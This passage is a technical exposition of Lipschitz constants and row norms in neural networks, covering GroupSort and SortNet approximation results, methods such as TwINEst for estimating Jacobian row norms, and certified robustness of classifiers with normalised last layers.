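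The two extreme choices are to switch at the first layer or at the last. *Uniform bounds for invariant subspace perturbations* (2019) uses the matrix form of the last-layer switch, in which the row norm of a product AB is at most the row norm of A times the spectral norm of B. The next table compares the two choices for three networks with four hidden values and one output, treated as linear maps.

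| First layer | Second layer | True constant | First-layer switch | Last-layer switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four copies of u | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| identity | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| four copies of u | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

In the original example, both switches give the exact answer. When the first layer is the identity, only the last-layer switch does, because the row sum of the second layer allows for all four hidden values changing by 1 at once, which is impossible for an input change of length 1. In the last row of the table, the first-layer switch is exact. The last-layer switch is not, because the spectral norm includes four hidden values that move together, although the second layer uses only one of them. The product of the row norms is 1 in all three cases but is the exact answer in only two, so the row norms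 alone cannot distinguish the cases.

Switching at a middle layer can give a smaller bound than switching at the first or last. For example, a network could have the identity as its first layer, four rows of (½, ½, ½, ½) as its second and the single row (1, 0, 0, 0) as its third. The second layer has a row norm of 1, but its spectral norm and row sum are both 2. Switching there gives K = 1, which is exact, while switching at the first or last layer gives K = 2.

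No choice of k accounts for cancellation between layers. If the second layer in the original example is (½, ½, −½, −½), the composed linear map is zero, but both choices of k still give a bound of 2.

For ordinary weights, a late switch is usually much better. Suppose a square layer of width 1,000 has random Gaussian entries, scaled so that a typical row has length 1. Its spectral norm is about 2 and its row sum about 25, so each such hidden layer after the switch multiplies the bound by about 25 instead of 2. Singla and colleagues' row-difference bound for deep networks is a form of the last-layer switch that uses differences between rows in place of the rows themselves. Row differences also work with an earlier switch. The last factor is then the largest ℓ1 distance between two rows of the final layer, and the radius is the margin divided by the new K, without the factor of 2.

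### Networks designed for the first-layer switch

Switching at the first layer makes sense for a network that keeps its row sums small by design. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) studies networks in which every layer satisfies a norm constraint, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Scaling the output by K changes that bound to K. The constraints are easy to impose, but they can prevent a network from representing very simple functions.

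For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value of a number x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the output row (1, 1) has a row sum of 2. Halving the row satisfies the constraint but also halves the function, so its slope is ½ instead of 1.

Anil and colleagues prove that no ReLU network can avoid this problem under spectral-norm constraints. Their theorem applies to networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and elementwise activations that never decrease and have slope at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

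The proof works backwards from the output. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, none with a norm above 1, so if the gradient has length 1, no factor can shorten the product. The last weight matrix is a single row, and the slopes of the activations multiply its entries by numbers between 0 and 1. The row keeps its length only if the slope is 1 wherever the entry is not zero. So every hidden unit that affects the output has an activation of slope 1 almost everywhere. For ReLU, this means the unit is always on. The activation then only adds a constant, so the last two layers merge into one linear layer. Repeating the argument merges the remaining layers.

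Trained networks show a milder version of this. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, and the largest stretch they observed on the training data was closer to 8. As they tightened the constraint, more units stayed positive for most inputs. In the worst case, about 10 per cent of units were positive for every training image and so added no nonlinearity.

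Anil and colleagues address this with an activation called GroupSort, which splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, (3, 5, 2, −1) becomes (5, 3, 2, −1). They call this version MaxMin, and the version that sorts the whole layer at once FullSort. Sorting only rearranges values, so the matrix of derivatives is a permutation matrix and the gradient keeps its length. Sorting also never increases the distance between two vectors in either ℓ2 or ℓ∞, so the mixed-norm bound applies. To compute the absolute value, the first layer outputs (x, −x), sorting gives (|x|, −|x|), and the output row (1, 0) selects |x|. The row norm of the first layer and the row sum of the second are both 1.

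### The approximation theorem and why it needs the row norm

The main theorem of Anil and colleagues concerns fully connected networks with one output and MaxMin activations, where the first weight matrix has a p→∞ norm of 1 and every later one has a row sum of 1. On any closed and bounded set of inputs, these networks can approximate every real-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓp norm as closely as desired. For p = 2, the first matrix's longest row must have length 1, so these are the constraints of the first-layer switch.

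The proof rests on a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating functions. It requires two properties of the networks.

- For any two inputs x and y, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between x and y, some network takes those values at those points. A linear function does this. Its gradient points along the line from x to y and has length at most 1, so it fits in a single row of the first layer.
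- If two networks f and g satisfy the constraints, then so do networks that compute the larger and the smaller of f and g. To build them, place the two networks side by side, by stacking their first weight matrices and arranging the later ones in separate blocks. The combined network computes both f and g, MaxMin sorts the pair, and an output row of (1, 0) or (0, 1) selects the larger or the smaller.

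The side-by-side construction needs norms that measure each row separately. Stacking two matrices leaves their rows unchanged, so the largest row norm of the stack is the larger of the two matrices' largest row norms. The spectral norm, however, can grow. Two stacked copies of the identity have a spectral norm of √2, although each copy has a spectral norm of 1. Anil and colleagues note that their proof therefore fails under spectral-norm constraints, and they leave open whether GroupSort networks with those constraints can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. In practice, they had found no function that such networks could not approximate.

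Zhang and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2022. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves universal approximation for a class of 1-Lipschitz residual networks, a different architecture in which layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it.

The theorem sets no limit on depth. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this theorem with the classical universal approximation theorem, which needs only two layers but does not limit the Lipschitz constant. Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2020), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, give bounds on depth and size. They constrain the first weight matrix to a 2→∞ norm of at most 1 and the others to row sums of at most 1, and their first lemma is the first-layer switch.

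Their construction uses the fact that any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of its linear pieces. If the function is 1-Lipschitz, each piece has a gradient of length at most 1, so the gradients can serve as the rows of the first layer. The later layers repeatedly compare values in pairs and pass on the larger or the smaller. When the regions on which the m pieces apply are convex, 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 layers and at most 3m² + m − 1 hidden units are enough, whatever the number of inputs.

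General functions need far larger networks. To approximate any 1-Lipschitz function of d inputs on the unit cube to within η, the construction uses on the order of (2√d/η)^(d²) units. For η = 0.1 and ignoring constants, this is 640,000 units for two inputs and about 7 × 10¹³ for three. The theorem guarantees that the constraints exclude no 1-Lipschitz function, but it is not evidence that a network of practical size can represent a good image classifier. Larger groups help somewhat, since with one input, groups of about 1/η values reduce the size from order 1/η² to order 1/η.

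A classifier needs several outputs, and *GAN Estimation of Lipschitz Optimal Transport Maps* (2022) extends the approximation result to any number of them. The 2→∞ view also suits this case. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods for high dimensional nonlinear parabolic partial differential equations* (2026) uses GroupSort networks in which every output is K-Lipschitz with respect to the Euclidean distance between inputs. With m outputs, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, measured with Euclidean length on both sides, can be as large as √m · K. A certificate that compares two logits does not incur the factor √m, because each logit changes by at most K times the length of the perturbation.

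### What the experiments measured

The main experiments by Anil and colleagues measure how much of the slope allowed by the constraint a network can use. The networks estimate the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest possible difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average values on the two distributions. Every 1-Lipschitz network gives a lower bound on this distance, so a higher bound means a more expressive network. In one experiment, they chose pairs of distributions for which the true distance is 1 and the optimal function is a cone of slope 1. Their results for four activations were as follows.

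| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(Maxout keeps only the largest value of each group.) ReLU networks recovered about half of the distance, and more depth helped them little.

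Anil and colleagues found a similar pattern on images. They trained image generators on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and estimated the distance between generated and real images. With orthonormal weights, replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised the estimate from 1.40 to 2.16 on MNIST and from 1.39 to 2.08 on CIFAR-10. Sorting in groups of nine raised it further, to 2.31 and 2.23. Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm instead, which lets the smaller singular values fall below 1, gave only 1.36 for MaxMin on MNIST.

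These results are evidence for sorting but not for the row norm, because all these networks had spectral-norm constraints. Anil and colleagues found it easier to train with those constraints, but the approximation theorem does not cover networks that use them.

The experiments by Tanielian and colleagues have the same gap. They fitted GroupSort networks to 100 noisy samples of a sine wave with a maximum slope of 1. Unconstrained ReLU networks overfitted and reached a Lipschitz constant of about 2.7, while constrained ReLU networks stayed well below 1 and fitted worse than the GroupSort networks. Without noise, the unconstrained ReLU networks did slightly better. The paper presents orthonormal weights as a way to enforce its constraints, but these weights guarantee only some of them. Each row has length 1, so the absolute values of its 20 weights in the hidden layers can sum to as much as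 √20, about 4.5. The networks are still 1-Lipschitz, but this follows from their spectral norms.

To study adversarial robustness, Anil and colleagues used ℓ∞ perturbations of MNIST images and limited the row sum of every layer, including the first. MaxMin networks had higher accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks. The paper states that a prediction is certified if its margin exceeds Kε/2, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. This condition is too weak, because the margin has to exceed 2Kε, as it does for a single layer.

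### Limits in the ℓ∞ norm

Constraining row sums also limits the radius a network can certify. Zhang and colleagues prove that every non-constant symmetric Boolean function of d inputs has a data set on which standard ℓ∞-Lipschitz networks can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d). A symmetric Boolean function takes inputs of 0 or 1 and depends only on how many of them are 1; examples are AND, OR, majority and parity. The earlier limit for recognising an all-ones vector is one case of this theorem. Standard ℓ∞-Lipschitz networks have row sums of at most 1 and 1-Lipschitz activations that act on one value at a time.

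The same weakness appears when the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a standard ℓ∞-Lipschitz network that tries to compute the maximum of d such inputs, or the k-th largest for any k, is wrong by at least

½ − 1/(2d)

at some point, regardless of its size. A constant output of ½ is never wrong by more than ½, so for large d even the best network hardly improves on it. A single layer that averages the inputs and adds ½ − 1/(2d) has exactly this worst error for the maximum, so extra layers and nonlinear activations gain nothing in the worst case. A row sum of 1 lets a unit give full weight to one input or spread its weight over many, but the maximum depends entirely on whichever input happens to be largest.

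Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU fails under row-sum constraints because the constrained linear layers cannot carry out basic logical operations, even with two inputs. Anil and colleagues instead attribute the failure to activations that shorten the gradient. But the theorem also applies to the absolute value used as an activation, which has slope 1 or −1 almost everywhere and never shortens the gradient.

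The theorem does not apply to GroupSort, which acts on several values together, but the number of layers still limits what a GroupSort network can approximate. A MaxMin network of any width needs more than ⌈log₂ d⌉ layers to approximate the maximum of d inputs to arbitrary accuracy. The knockout construction of Tanielian and colleagues uses ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1 layers, the fewest possible. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is 11 layers. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work used MaxMin networks of at most four layers, for which the worst-case error in approximating the maximum of 784 inputs is at least 0.495.

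Some Boolean functions of d variables need a network with depth proportional to d. Zhang and colleagues show that if a MaxMin network represents a Boolean function, a network of the same shape can represent it with at most one nonzero weight per row, equal to 1 or −1. Such a network is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each. A circuit with one output and M layers has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, while most Boolean functions need on the order of 2^d/d gates, so M has to grow in proportion to d. This doesn't contradict the approximation theorem of Anil and colleagues, which allows any depth.

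SortNet remedies this by giving each unit access to the full sorted list of its inputs. A unit adds its own biases to the inputs, applies an activation, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum whose weights have an ℓ1 norm of at most 1. A unit with all its weight on the first position returns the maximum. If the activation is also the absolute value, the network is an ℓ∞-distance network, an earlier design whose units compute the ℓ∞ distance between the input and a stored vector. Two layers of these units can represent every Boolean function.

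Sorting thousands of values in every unit would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues choose weights of (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for a fixed ρ between 0 and 1. With these weights, a unit needs no sorting during training. It keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ, replaces the others with zero and takes the maximum. If no value is negative, the expected result equals the weighted sum.

On MNIST, SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 98.14 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and 93.40 per cent at 0.3. Zhang and colleagues list 79 and 2 per cent for a MaxMin network. The best ℓ∞-distance networks had already achieved most of this gain, with 97.95 and 93.20 per cent. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, SortNet certified 40.39 per cent of test images, compared with 40.06 per cent for an ℓ∞-distance network.

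These limits and results are all for ℓ∞ budgets, and Zhang and colleagues state that their theorems do not carry over to ℓ2. Under spectral-norm constraints, MaxMin and the absolute value have equal expressive power, and networks of this kind have done well in practice. However, the limits still partly apply under an ℓ2 budget if a network satisfies the constraints of the first-layer switch. If its activations act on one value at a time, the layers after the first form a standard ℓ∞-Lipschitz network, so they cannot reliably pick out the largest of the first layer's outputs. With a later switch, fewer layers have to satisfy row-sum constraints, and with a switch at the last layer, none do.

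## How is the norm computed for layers, convolutions and whole networks?

For a single layer, one pass over the weights (the matrix of a dense layer or the filters of a convolutional layer) gives the row norm. For a whole network at one input, the norm is that of the Jacobian, and one backward pass per class gives the Jacobian's rows exactly. When there are too many classes for that, random methods can estimate the norm from fewer passes, but their estimates can be too low, which makes them unsafe for certificates.

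### Dense layers

Computing the row norm of a matrix with m rows and n columns takes mn multiplications, one to square each entry. Each step of power iteration for the spectral norm takes 2mn. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the row norm takes a million multiplications, and 100 steps of power iteration take 200 million.

The number of steps power iteration needs depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. If the second is 99 per cent of the first, each step reduces the unwanted part of the vector by about 2 per cent, and reducing it tenfold takes about 115 steps. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) reports an experiment in which power iteration needed up to 5,000 steps to match a reference value to numerical precision.

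Gram iteration, the alternative in the same paper, needed fewer than 12. It repeatedly replaces W by WᵀW, which squares every singular value, so the largest is soon much larger than the rest. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result and applies one square root for each squaring, which gives a value close to the spectral norm of W. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so this value is never too low, apart from rounding errors. That makes it safer than power iteration in a certificate. But each round multiplies two whole matrices, which takes about a billion multiplications for the layer above.

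The difference in compute matters less during training. Weights change slowly between updates, so power iteration can start from the vectors it found last time, as *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) suggests for convolutions. A few steps per update may then be enough.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each output is the inner product of one filter with the patch of the input beneath it. In the equivalent matrix, the row for that output holds the filter's weights in the patch's columns and zeros elsewhere. Moving the filter puts the same weights in different columns, so all of a filter's rows have the same ℓ2 norm. The row norm of the layer is therefore the largest ℓ2 norm among its filters.

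A 3×3 filter over 64 input channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. If every weight has size 0.05, the filter's length is 0.05 × √576 = 1.2. If the layer has 64 such filters and works on a 32×32 map, its equivalent matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. But the layer has only 36,864 weights, and one pass over them gives the row norm. A larger image adds rows to the matrix but doesn't change the norm, because the new rows contain the same filters.

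The maximum absolute row sum is just as easy to find, since it is the largest ℓ1 norm of any filter (28.8 in this example). A mixed-norm bound that switches to ℓ∞ at the first layer needs only these two norms, so computing it takes one pass over the network's weights.

The spectral norm is harder to find because it depends on how the shifted filters overlap. A 3×3 filter over one channel, with nine weights of 1/3, has length 1. With circular padding, in which a filter that runs over one edge continues at the opposite edge, every output on an image of constant brightness is 3 times the brightness, and the spectral norm is 3. For an n×n map with this padding, *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) computes the spectral norms of n² small matrices, each with one row per output channel and one column per input channel, and takes the largest. The layer with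 64 filters needs 1,024 matrices of size 64×64. Power iteration works for any padding, but it has to apply the convolution, the network's most compute-intensive operation, several times per gradient step, as *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) points out.

Many networks instead use zero padding, which surrounds the map with zeros so that the output is the same size as the input. An adversary cannot change these zeros, so the row leaves out the weights that fall on them. In the example, a row for an edge position keeps 384 of its 576 weights and has length 0.98, and a row for a corner keeps 256 and has length 0.8. Rows for interior positions keep the whole filter, so the norm is still 1.2.

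The filter's length exceeds the norm only if the filter never fits inside the map, as when a 3×3 filter runs over a 2×2 map. In that example, every row has length 0.8. The filter's length is still an upper bound, so a certificate that uses it is valid.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each channel. At test time, it subtracts a stored mean, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. The mean and the shift cancel when two inputs are compared. If it directly follows a convolution, it therefore multiplies every row for channel c by γ_c/σ_c, where σ_c is the stored standard deviation, including the small constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. With f_c for the filter of channel c, the row norm of the two steps together is

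the largest value of |γ_c| · ‖f_c‖2 / σ_c over all channels c.

The longest filter does not always give the longest row after rescaling. Suppose two filters have lengths 1.2 and 0.5, their channels have standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, and both scales are 1. The rescaled rows have lengths 0.6 and 2.5, so the shorter filter determines the norm. Multiplying the largest filter length by the largest scaling factor would give 1.2 × 5 = 6, which is a valid upper bound but more than twice the actual norm.

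Batch normalisation directly before a linear layer scales the columns of the weight matrix instead of the rows, so the program has to rescale the weights for each input channel before it computes the filters' norms. The formula holds only when batch normalisation uses stored statistics, because during training it uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, which makes the output for one image depend on the others.

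### The Jacobian at one input

Row i of a network's Jacobian J is the gradient of logit i with respect to the input. Its Euclidean length is the fastest rate at which that logit can change as the input starts to move. The two-to-infinity norm of J is the largest of these lengths. Backpropagating from one logit gives its whole row, so computing the norm exactly for a network with ten classes takes ten backward passes. Backpropagating from the difference between two logits gives the difference between their rows, so nine passes are enough to find how fast the gap between the predicted class's logit and each of the others can shrink.

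However, even the exact norm at one input gives no certified radius, because a ReLU network is linear only in a region around that input and the gradients can be longer outside it. A certificate needs a bound on the gradients at every input within the radius.

Repeating the exact computation for many images and classes takes too much computation. An ordinary training step runs one backward pass per image. Computing the row norm as well would add 100 passes per image for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

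Automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by the Jacobian J or its transpose without building the matrix. A backward pass from a weighted sum of the logits gives Jᵀy, where y holds the weights. The product Jv gives the rate at which each logit changes as the input moves along v. Tsyganov and colleagues estimate that either product takes about as much computation as one backward pass.

The problem is then to find the longest row of a matrix A from a small number of products with A and Aᵀ. *Make the most of what you have* (Epperly, 2025), a thesis on randomised matrix algorithms, points out that a program can always recover the whole matrix with as many products as the smaller of its two dimensions. An estimate is therefore useful only if it takes far fewer products.

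### The adaptive power method

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses a form of power iteration adapted to p→q norms of the Jacobian, including the 2→∞ norm. Each step has a forward and a backward pass.

1. Start with a random vector x.
2. Compute Ax and find the entry with the largest absolute value. Call its position k.
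3. Multiply Aᵀ by a vector with +1 or −1 in position k, matching the sign of that entry, and zeros elsewhere. The result is row k, up to sign.
4. Scale this row to length 1, use it as the new x and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the method returns the largest absolute value in Ax.

Tsyganov and colleagues show that this can fail even on diag(2, 1), which has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and a row norm of 2. If the random start is x = (a, b), then Ax = (2a, b), and the method picks the wrong row whenever |b| > 2|a|. For independent normal a and b, this has probability (2/π) · arctan(1/2), or about 0.295. The new x is then (0, 1) or (0, −1), and only the second entry of Ax is nonzero, so the method picks the same row again and returns 1 however long it runs.

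The method settles on a row that isn't the longest, although the paper calls this divergence. The same happens with many other matrices. Once x points along row wₖ, the method moves to another row wⱼ only if |wⱼ·wₖ| > ‖wₖ‖₂². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the new row must then be longer, so the method eventually stops. If the rows are at right angles to each other, it never leaves the first row it picks.

Restarting from several random vectors and keeping the largest result helps with small matrices. For diag(2, 1), the probability that five independent starts all fail is about 0.002. Restarts help less when there are thousands of rows in random directions. Such rows are nearly at right angles to each other, so each start tends to stop at the row whose dot product with the random vector is largest in absolute value.

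### How TwINEst finds the longest row

Tsyganov and colleagues propose a method called TwINEst, which estimates all the row lengths at once and then measures the row with the largest estimate. The estimates come from the matrix AAᵀ, whose diagonal entries are the squared row lengths.

To estimate the diagonal, TwINEst draws a vector X of random signs, one per row, and multiplies each entry of AAᵀX by the matching sign. Entry i of the result is

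‖wᵢ‖₂² + the sum of XᵢXⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) over all j ≠ i.

The product XᵢXⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the unwanted terms average toward zero over many samples. The method has three steps.

1. Draw s sign vectors, compute the estimate for each and average the results.
2. Find the row with the largest average.
3. Compute this row exactly with one more product with Aᵀ, and return its length.

For a Jacobian with one row per logit, each sample involves adding and subtracting the logits at random, taking the gradient of the total and computing how fast each logit changes along that gradient. The method's last step is an ordinary backward pass from a single logit.

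The classifier with rows (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0) has squared row lengths of 5, 5 and 4. Only four of the eight sign patterns need checking, because reversing all the signs gives the same result.

| Signs | Estimated squared lengths | Row with the largest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 12, 12, 12 | three-way tie |
| (1, 1, −1) | 4, 4, −4 | first or second |
| (1, −1, 1) | 6, −2, 4 | first |
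| (−1, 1, 1) | −2, 6, 4 | second |

The estimates average exactly 5, 5 and 4 over the four cases. Individual estimates are poor, and some are negative, which is impossible for a squared length. But three of the four cases still lead to a longest row, and the last step then returns exactly √5. The rows of diag(2, 1) are at right angles, so there are no unwanted terms and a single sample always gives the right answer.

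### How many samples it needs

The number of samples depends on the gap Δ between the largest squared row length and the next largest value. Let R be the row norm of AAᵀ after setting its diagonal to zero, which measures how much the rows overlap. Tsyganov and colleagues prove that TwINEst returns the exact norm with probability at least 1 − α if

s > 8 ln(2m/α) · R² / Δ².

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, to show that all m estimates are within R · √(2 ln(2m/α) / s) of the true squared lengths with probability at least 1 − α. If this error is below Δ/2, no shorter row can have a larger estimate than the longest row.

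Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed, but a smaller gap also means that choosing the wrong row causes a smaller error. If several rows tie for the longest, any of them gives the right answer. Replacing Δ in the formula by a tolerance τ gives the number of samples needed to estimate the squared norm to within τ. The version that Tsyganov and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 states this result for the norm itself, with a factor of 2 in place of 8. That cannot hold in general, because multiplying A by a small number would then reduce the number of samples needed for the same relative accuracy.

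A refinement called TwINEst++ deals first with the directions that account for most of AAᵀ. It spends a third of its budget on multiplying AAᵀ by random sign vectors, which shows roughly where those directions lie. With another third, it computes their contribution to the diagonal exactly. It then uses random signs only for what remains, adds the two parts and measures the best row as before. Its guarantee is

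s > C · (√ln(2/α) · ‖A‖F² / Δ + ln(1/α)),

where ‖A‖F is the Frobenius norm and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Halving the gap now only doubles the main term. In return, the Frobenius norm includes every row at full length, so plain TwINEst can still be better when the rows overlap little.

### Results on large matrices

Tsyganov and colleagues tested the methods on random 5,000 × 5,000 matrices and averaged the results over 500 trials. They scaled the rows so that the longest had a squared length of 1 + Δ, the second longest 1, and the others random values between 0 and 1. For Δ = 0.1, TwINEst was consistently accurate after about 400 iterations. The adaptive power method's error stayed flat with more iterations, as expected when the rows are nearly at right angles.

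The theorem requires far more samples than the experiment needed. For these matrices, R² is about 0.55, so the theorem requires about 5,400 samples to guarantee a success probability of 95 per cent. That is more than the 5,000 products that would give every entry of the matrix. For Δ = 0.01, it requires about 490,000 samples, although mistaking the second-longest row for the longest would change the norm by only 0.5 per cent. Even if C were 1, the guarantee for TwINEst++ would require fewer samples than the guarantee for plain TwINEst only for gaps below about 0.01.

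The other test used the tall CIFAR-100 Jacobian mentioned earlier, from a WideResNet-16-10 classifier. TwINEst++ converged quickly and clearly beat the other methods, while the adaptive power method again failed to converge. But the matrix has only 100 columns, so its rank is at most 100 and TwINEst++ can capture all of it with 100 random vectors, leaving nothing to estimate. A hundred backward passes would also have given the whole Jacobian exactly. The experiment shows that the refinement works on a real network, but not that it saves computation there. Random estimates are more useful when a program can compute only a few products per image, or when both dimensions of the matrix are very large.

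### A simpler estimate of the row lengths

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss estimator is an alternative to TwINEst that uses no products with Aᵀ until the final measurement. It multiplies A by random vectors and averages the square of each output coordinate over those vectors. For a Jacobian, this means perturbing the image in random directions and recording how much each logit changes.

*Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) recommends this Johnson–Lindenstrauss estimator over a diagonal estimator applied to AAᵀ. With s random vectors, its typical relative error for each squared row length is at most √(2/s), regardless of the other rows. With a diagonal estimator, a single long row can spoil the estimates for all the others. Epperly's thesis compares the two on a matrix with 100,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss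 estimates were close to the true values, while the diagonal estimates were often negative and almost uninformative.

Whether TwINEst's estimator or the Johnson–Lindenstrauss estimator is better depends on the angles between the rows. If all m rows have the same length and every pair has cosine c, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss estimator has the smaller variance for the same number of products when c exceeds 1/√(m − 1), which is about 0.10 for 100 rows and 0.03 for 1,000. On the random matrices of Tsyganov and colleagues, TwINEst's estimator has about half the variance for the longest rows, so it suits their test. For logits whose gradients overlap substantially, it would make sense to find the longest row with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss estimator and then measure that row exactly, as TwINEst does.

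### Why the estimate can be too low but never too high

TwINEst returns the length of an actual row of A, so its answer is never too high. The answer is exact if it picks the longest row and too low otherwise. Tsyganov and colleagues also tested a version that skips measuring the row and instead returns the square root of the largest estimate. This version's answer can be too high or too low, and TwINEst was consistently more accurate.

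Underestimating the norm does little harm in a training penalty, because training still shortens a long row, and the next step draws new signs and may pick the longest. In a certificate, the same error would make the radius too large, and a program can't detect it without measuring the other rows.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss estimator can provide an upper bound on the row norm that holds with high probability. With 6 ln(2m/α)/η² Gaussian random vectors, all m estimated squared lengths are within a relative error η of the truth with probability at least 1 − α. For 1,000 classes, η = 0.5 and a probability of 95 per cent, this takes 255 products instead of 1,000 backward passes. With that probability, the row norm is at most √2 times the largest estimated length. For η = 0.1, the estimator would need about 6,400 products, so computing the rows exactly would take less computation.

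A much cruder bound needs only two matrix-vector products. Epperly and colleagues show that an estimate of the Frobenius norm from two Gaussian vectors has a less than 1 per cent chance of being under a tenth of the true value. Ten times this estimate is therefore almost always an upper bound on the Frobenius norm, and hence on the row norm, which is never larger.

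## How do certified classifiers use row norms in their last layer?

Many certified classifiers keep every layer before the last from increasing Euclidean distances, so only the last layer's weights appear in the certificate. The network can then be certified like a linear classifier that takes the network's internal features as input instead of pixels. Some designs make the rows of the last layer orthonormal. Others only require each row to have length 1, which sets the two-to-infinity norm to 1, and divide the top class's lead over each other class by the distance between the two classes' rows. Switching from orthonormal rows to unit rows raised certified accuracy by about four percentage points in most of the networks tested with 100 classes, but usually made little difference with ten.

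### Why only the last layer appears in the certificate

The network has the form f(x) = W g(x) + b, where g stands for all the layers before the last and g(x) is the list of features they compute. If each of these layers is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, so is g. An adversary who moves the image by at most ε therefore moves the features by at most ε. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call 1-Lipschitz layers by far the most common design. Certifying an image takes a single run of the network, because that run gives the logits used in the certificate.

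The exact distance formula for a linear classifier now applies to the features, so the certified radius for a prediction of class k is the smallest value of marginⱼ / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖2 over all rivals j. For the image, this radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because g may shrink some changes to the image and because the nearest boundary point in feature space may not be the features of any image. All the slack therefore comes from the earlier layers, which is why designers prefer layers that preserve lengths, such as orthogonal matrices and MaxMin. For two classes, Brau and colleagues note that the certificate equals the true distance near the boundary if the difference between the two scores is smooth and has a gradient of length exactly 1 there.

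The certificate is valid only if the earlier layers are 1-Lipschitz. Singla and colleagues build their convolutions from an infinite series that they cut short, so the layers are only approximately orthogonal. They bound the error at 2.42 × 10⁻⁶ per layer, which gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.0001 over 40 layers. When they measured the constants by power iteration, the largest deviation from 1 was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and correcting for it lowered a few certified accuracies by 0.01 percentage points. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use layers that don't need a series, and they cite a warning from earlier work that cutting the series short can break the 1-Lipschitz property.

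A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that confidently misclassifies an image gets a certificate that it will give nearby images the same wrong label.

### What an orthogonal last layer costs

The simplest way to complete the design is to give the last layer orthonormal rows, which makes it 1-Lipschitz as well. Any two of these rows are √2 apart, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

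This constraint gets harder to satisfy as the number of classes grows. Every pair of rows must be orthogonal, and there are 45 pairs for ten classes, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. A matrix also cannot have more orthonormal rows than columns, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs at least 1,000 features.

Singla and colleagues explain how the constraint interferes with training. Suppose a training step should raise the logit of the correct class for some image. The row for that class has a fixed length, so it can only turn towards the image's features. If this brings it closer to the row of another class, that row has to turn away to restore the right angle, and the other rows may have to move too. Learning about one class therefore makes the network forget some of what it has learned about the others. The argument is a little too strong, because a layer with more features than classes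 has directions orthogonal to every row, and a row can turn towards those without moving the others. But an image's features will usually also point partly along the rows of other classes.

Orthonormal rows are also all the same distance apart, however similar their classes are. CIFAR-100 includes five kinds of tree, and in an orthogonal last layer the rows for oak and maple must be as far apart as those for oak and bus.

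### Last-layer normalisation

Singla and colleagues first tried leaving W unconstrained and using the row-difference bound. Training then often produced long rows and small certificates. They attribute this to the larger row differences in the denominator. That can't be the whole explanation, since doubling every row and bias also doubles the leads, which leaves the certificates unchanged.

The training loss is a more likely cause. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, falls as the correct logit's lead over the others grows. Longer rows can increase this lead without moving the features further from a boundary. Once the loss is small, its gradient no longer pushes the network towards larger margins, as the paper notes in another context. If the rows have fixed lengths, the network can increase the lead only by moving the features, changing the rows' directions or adjusting the biases.

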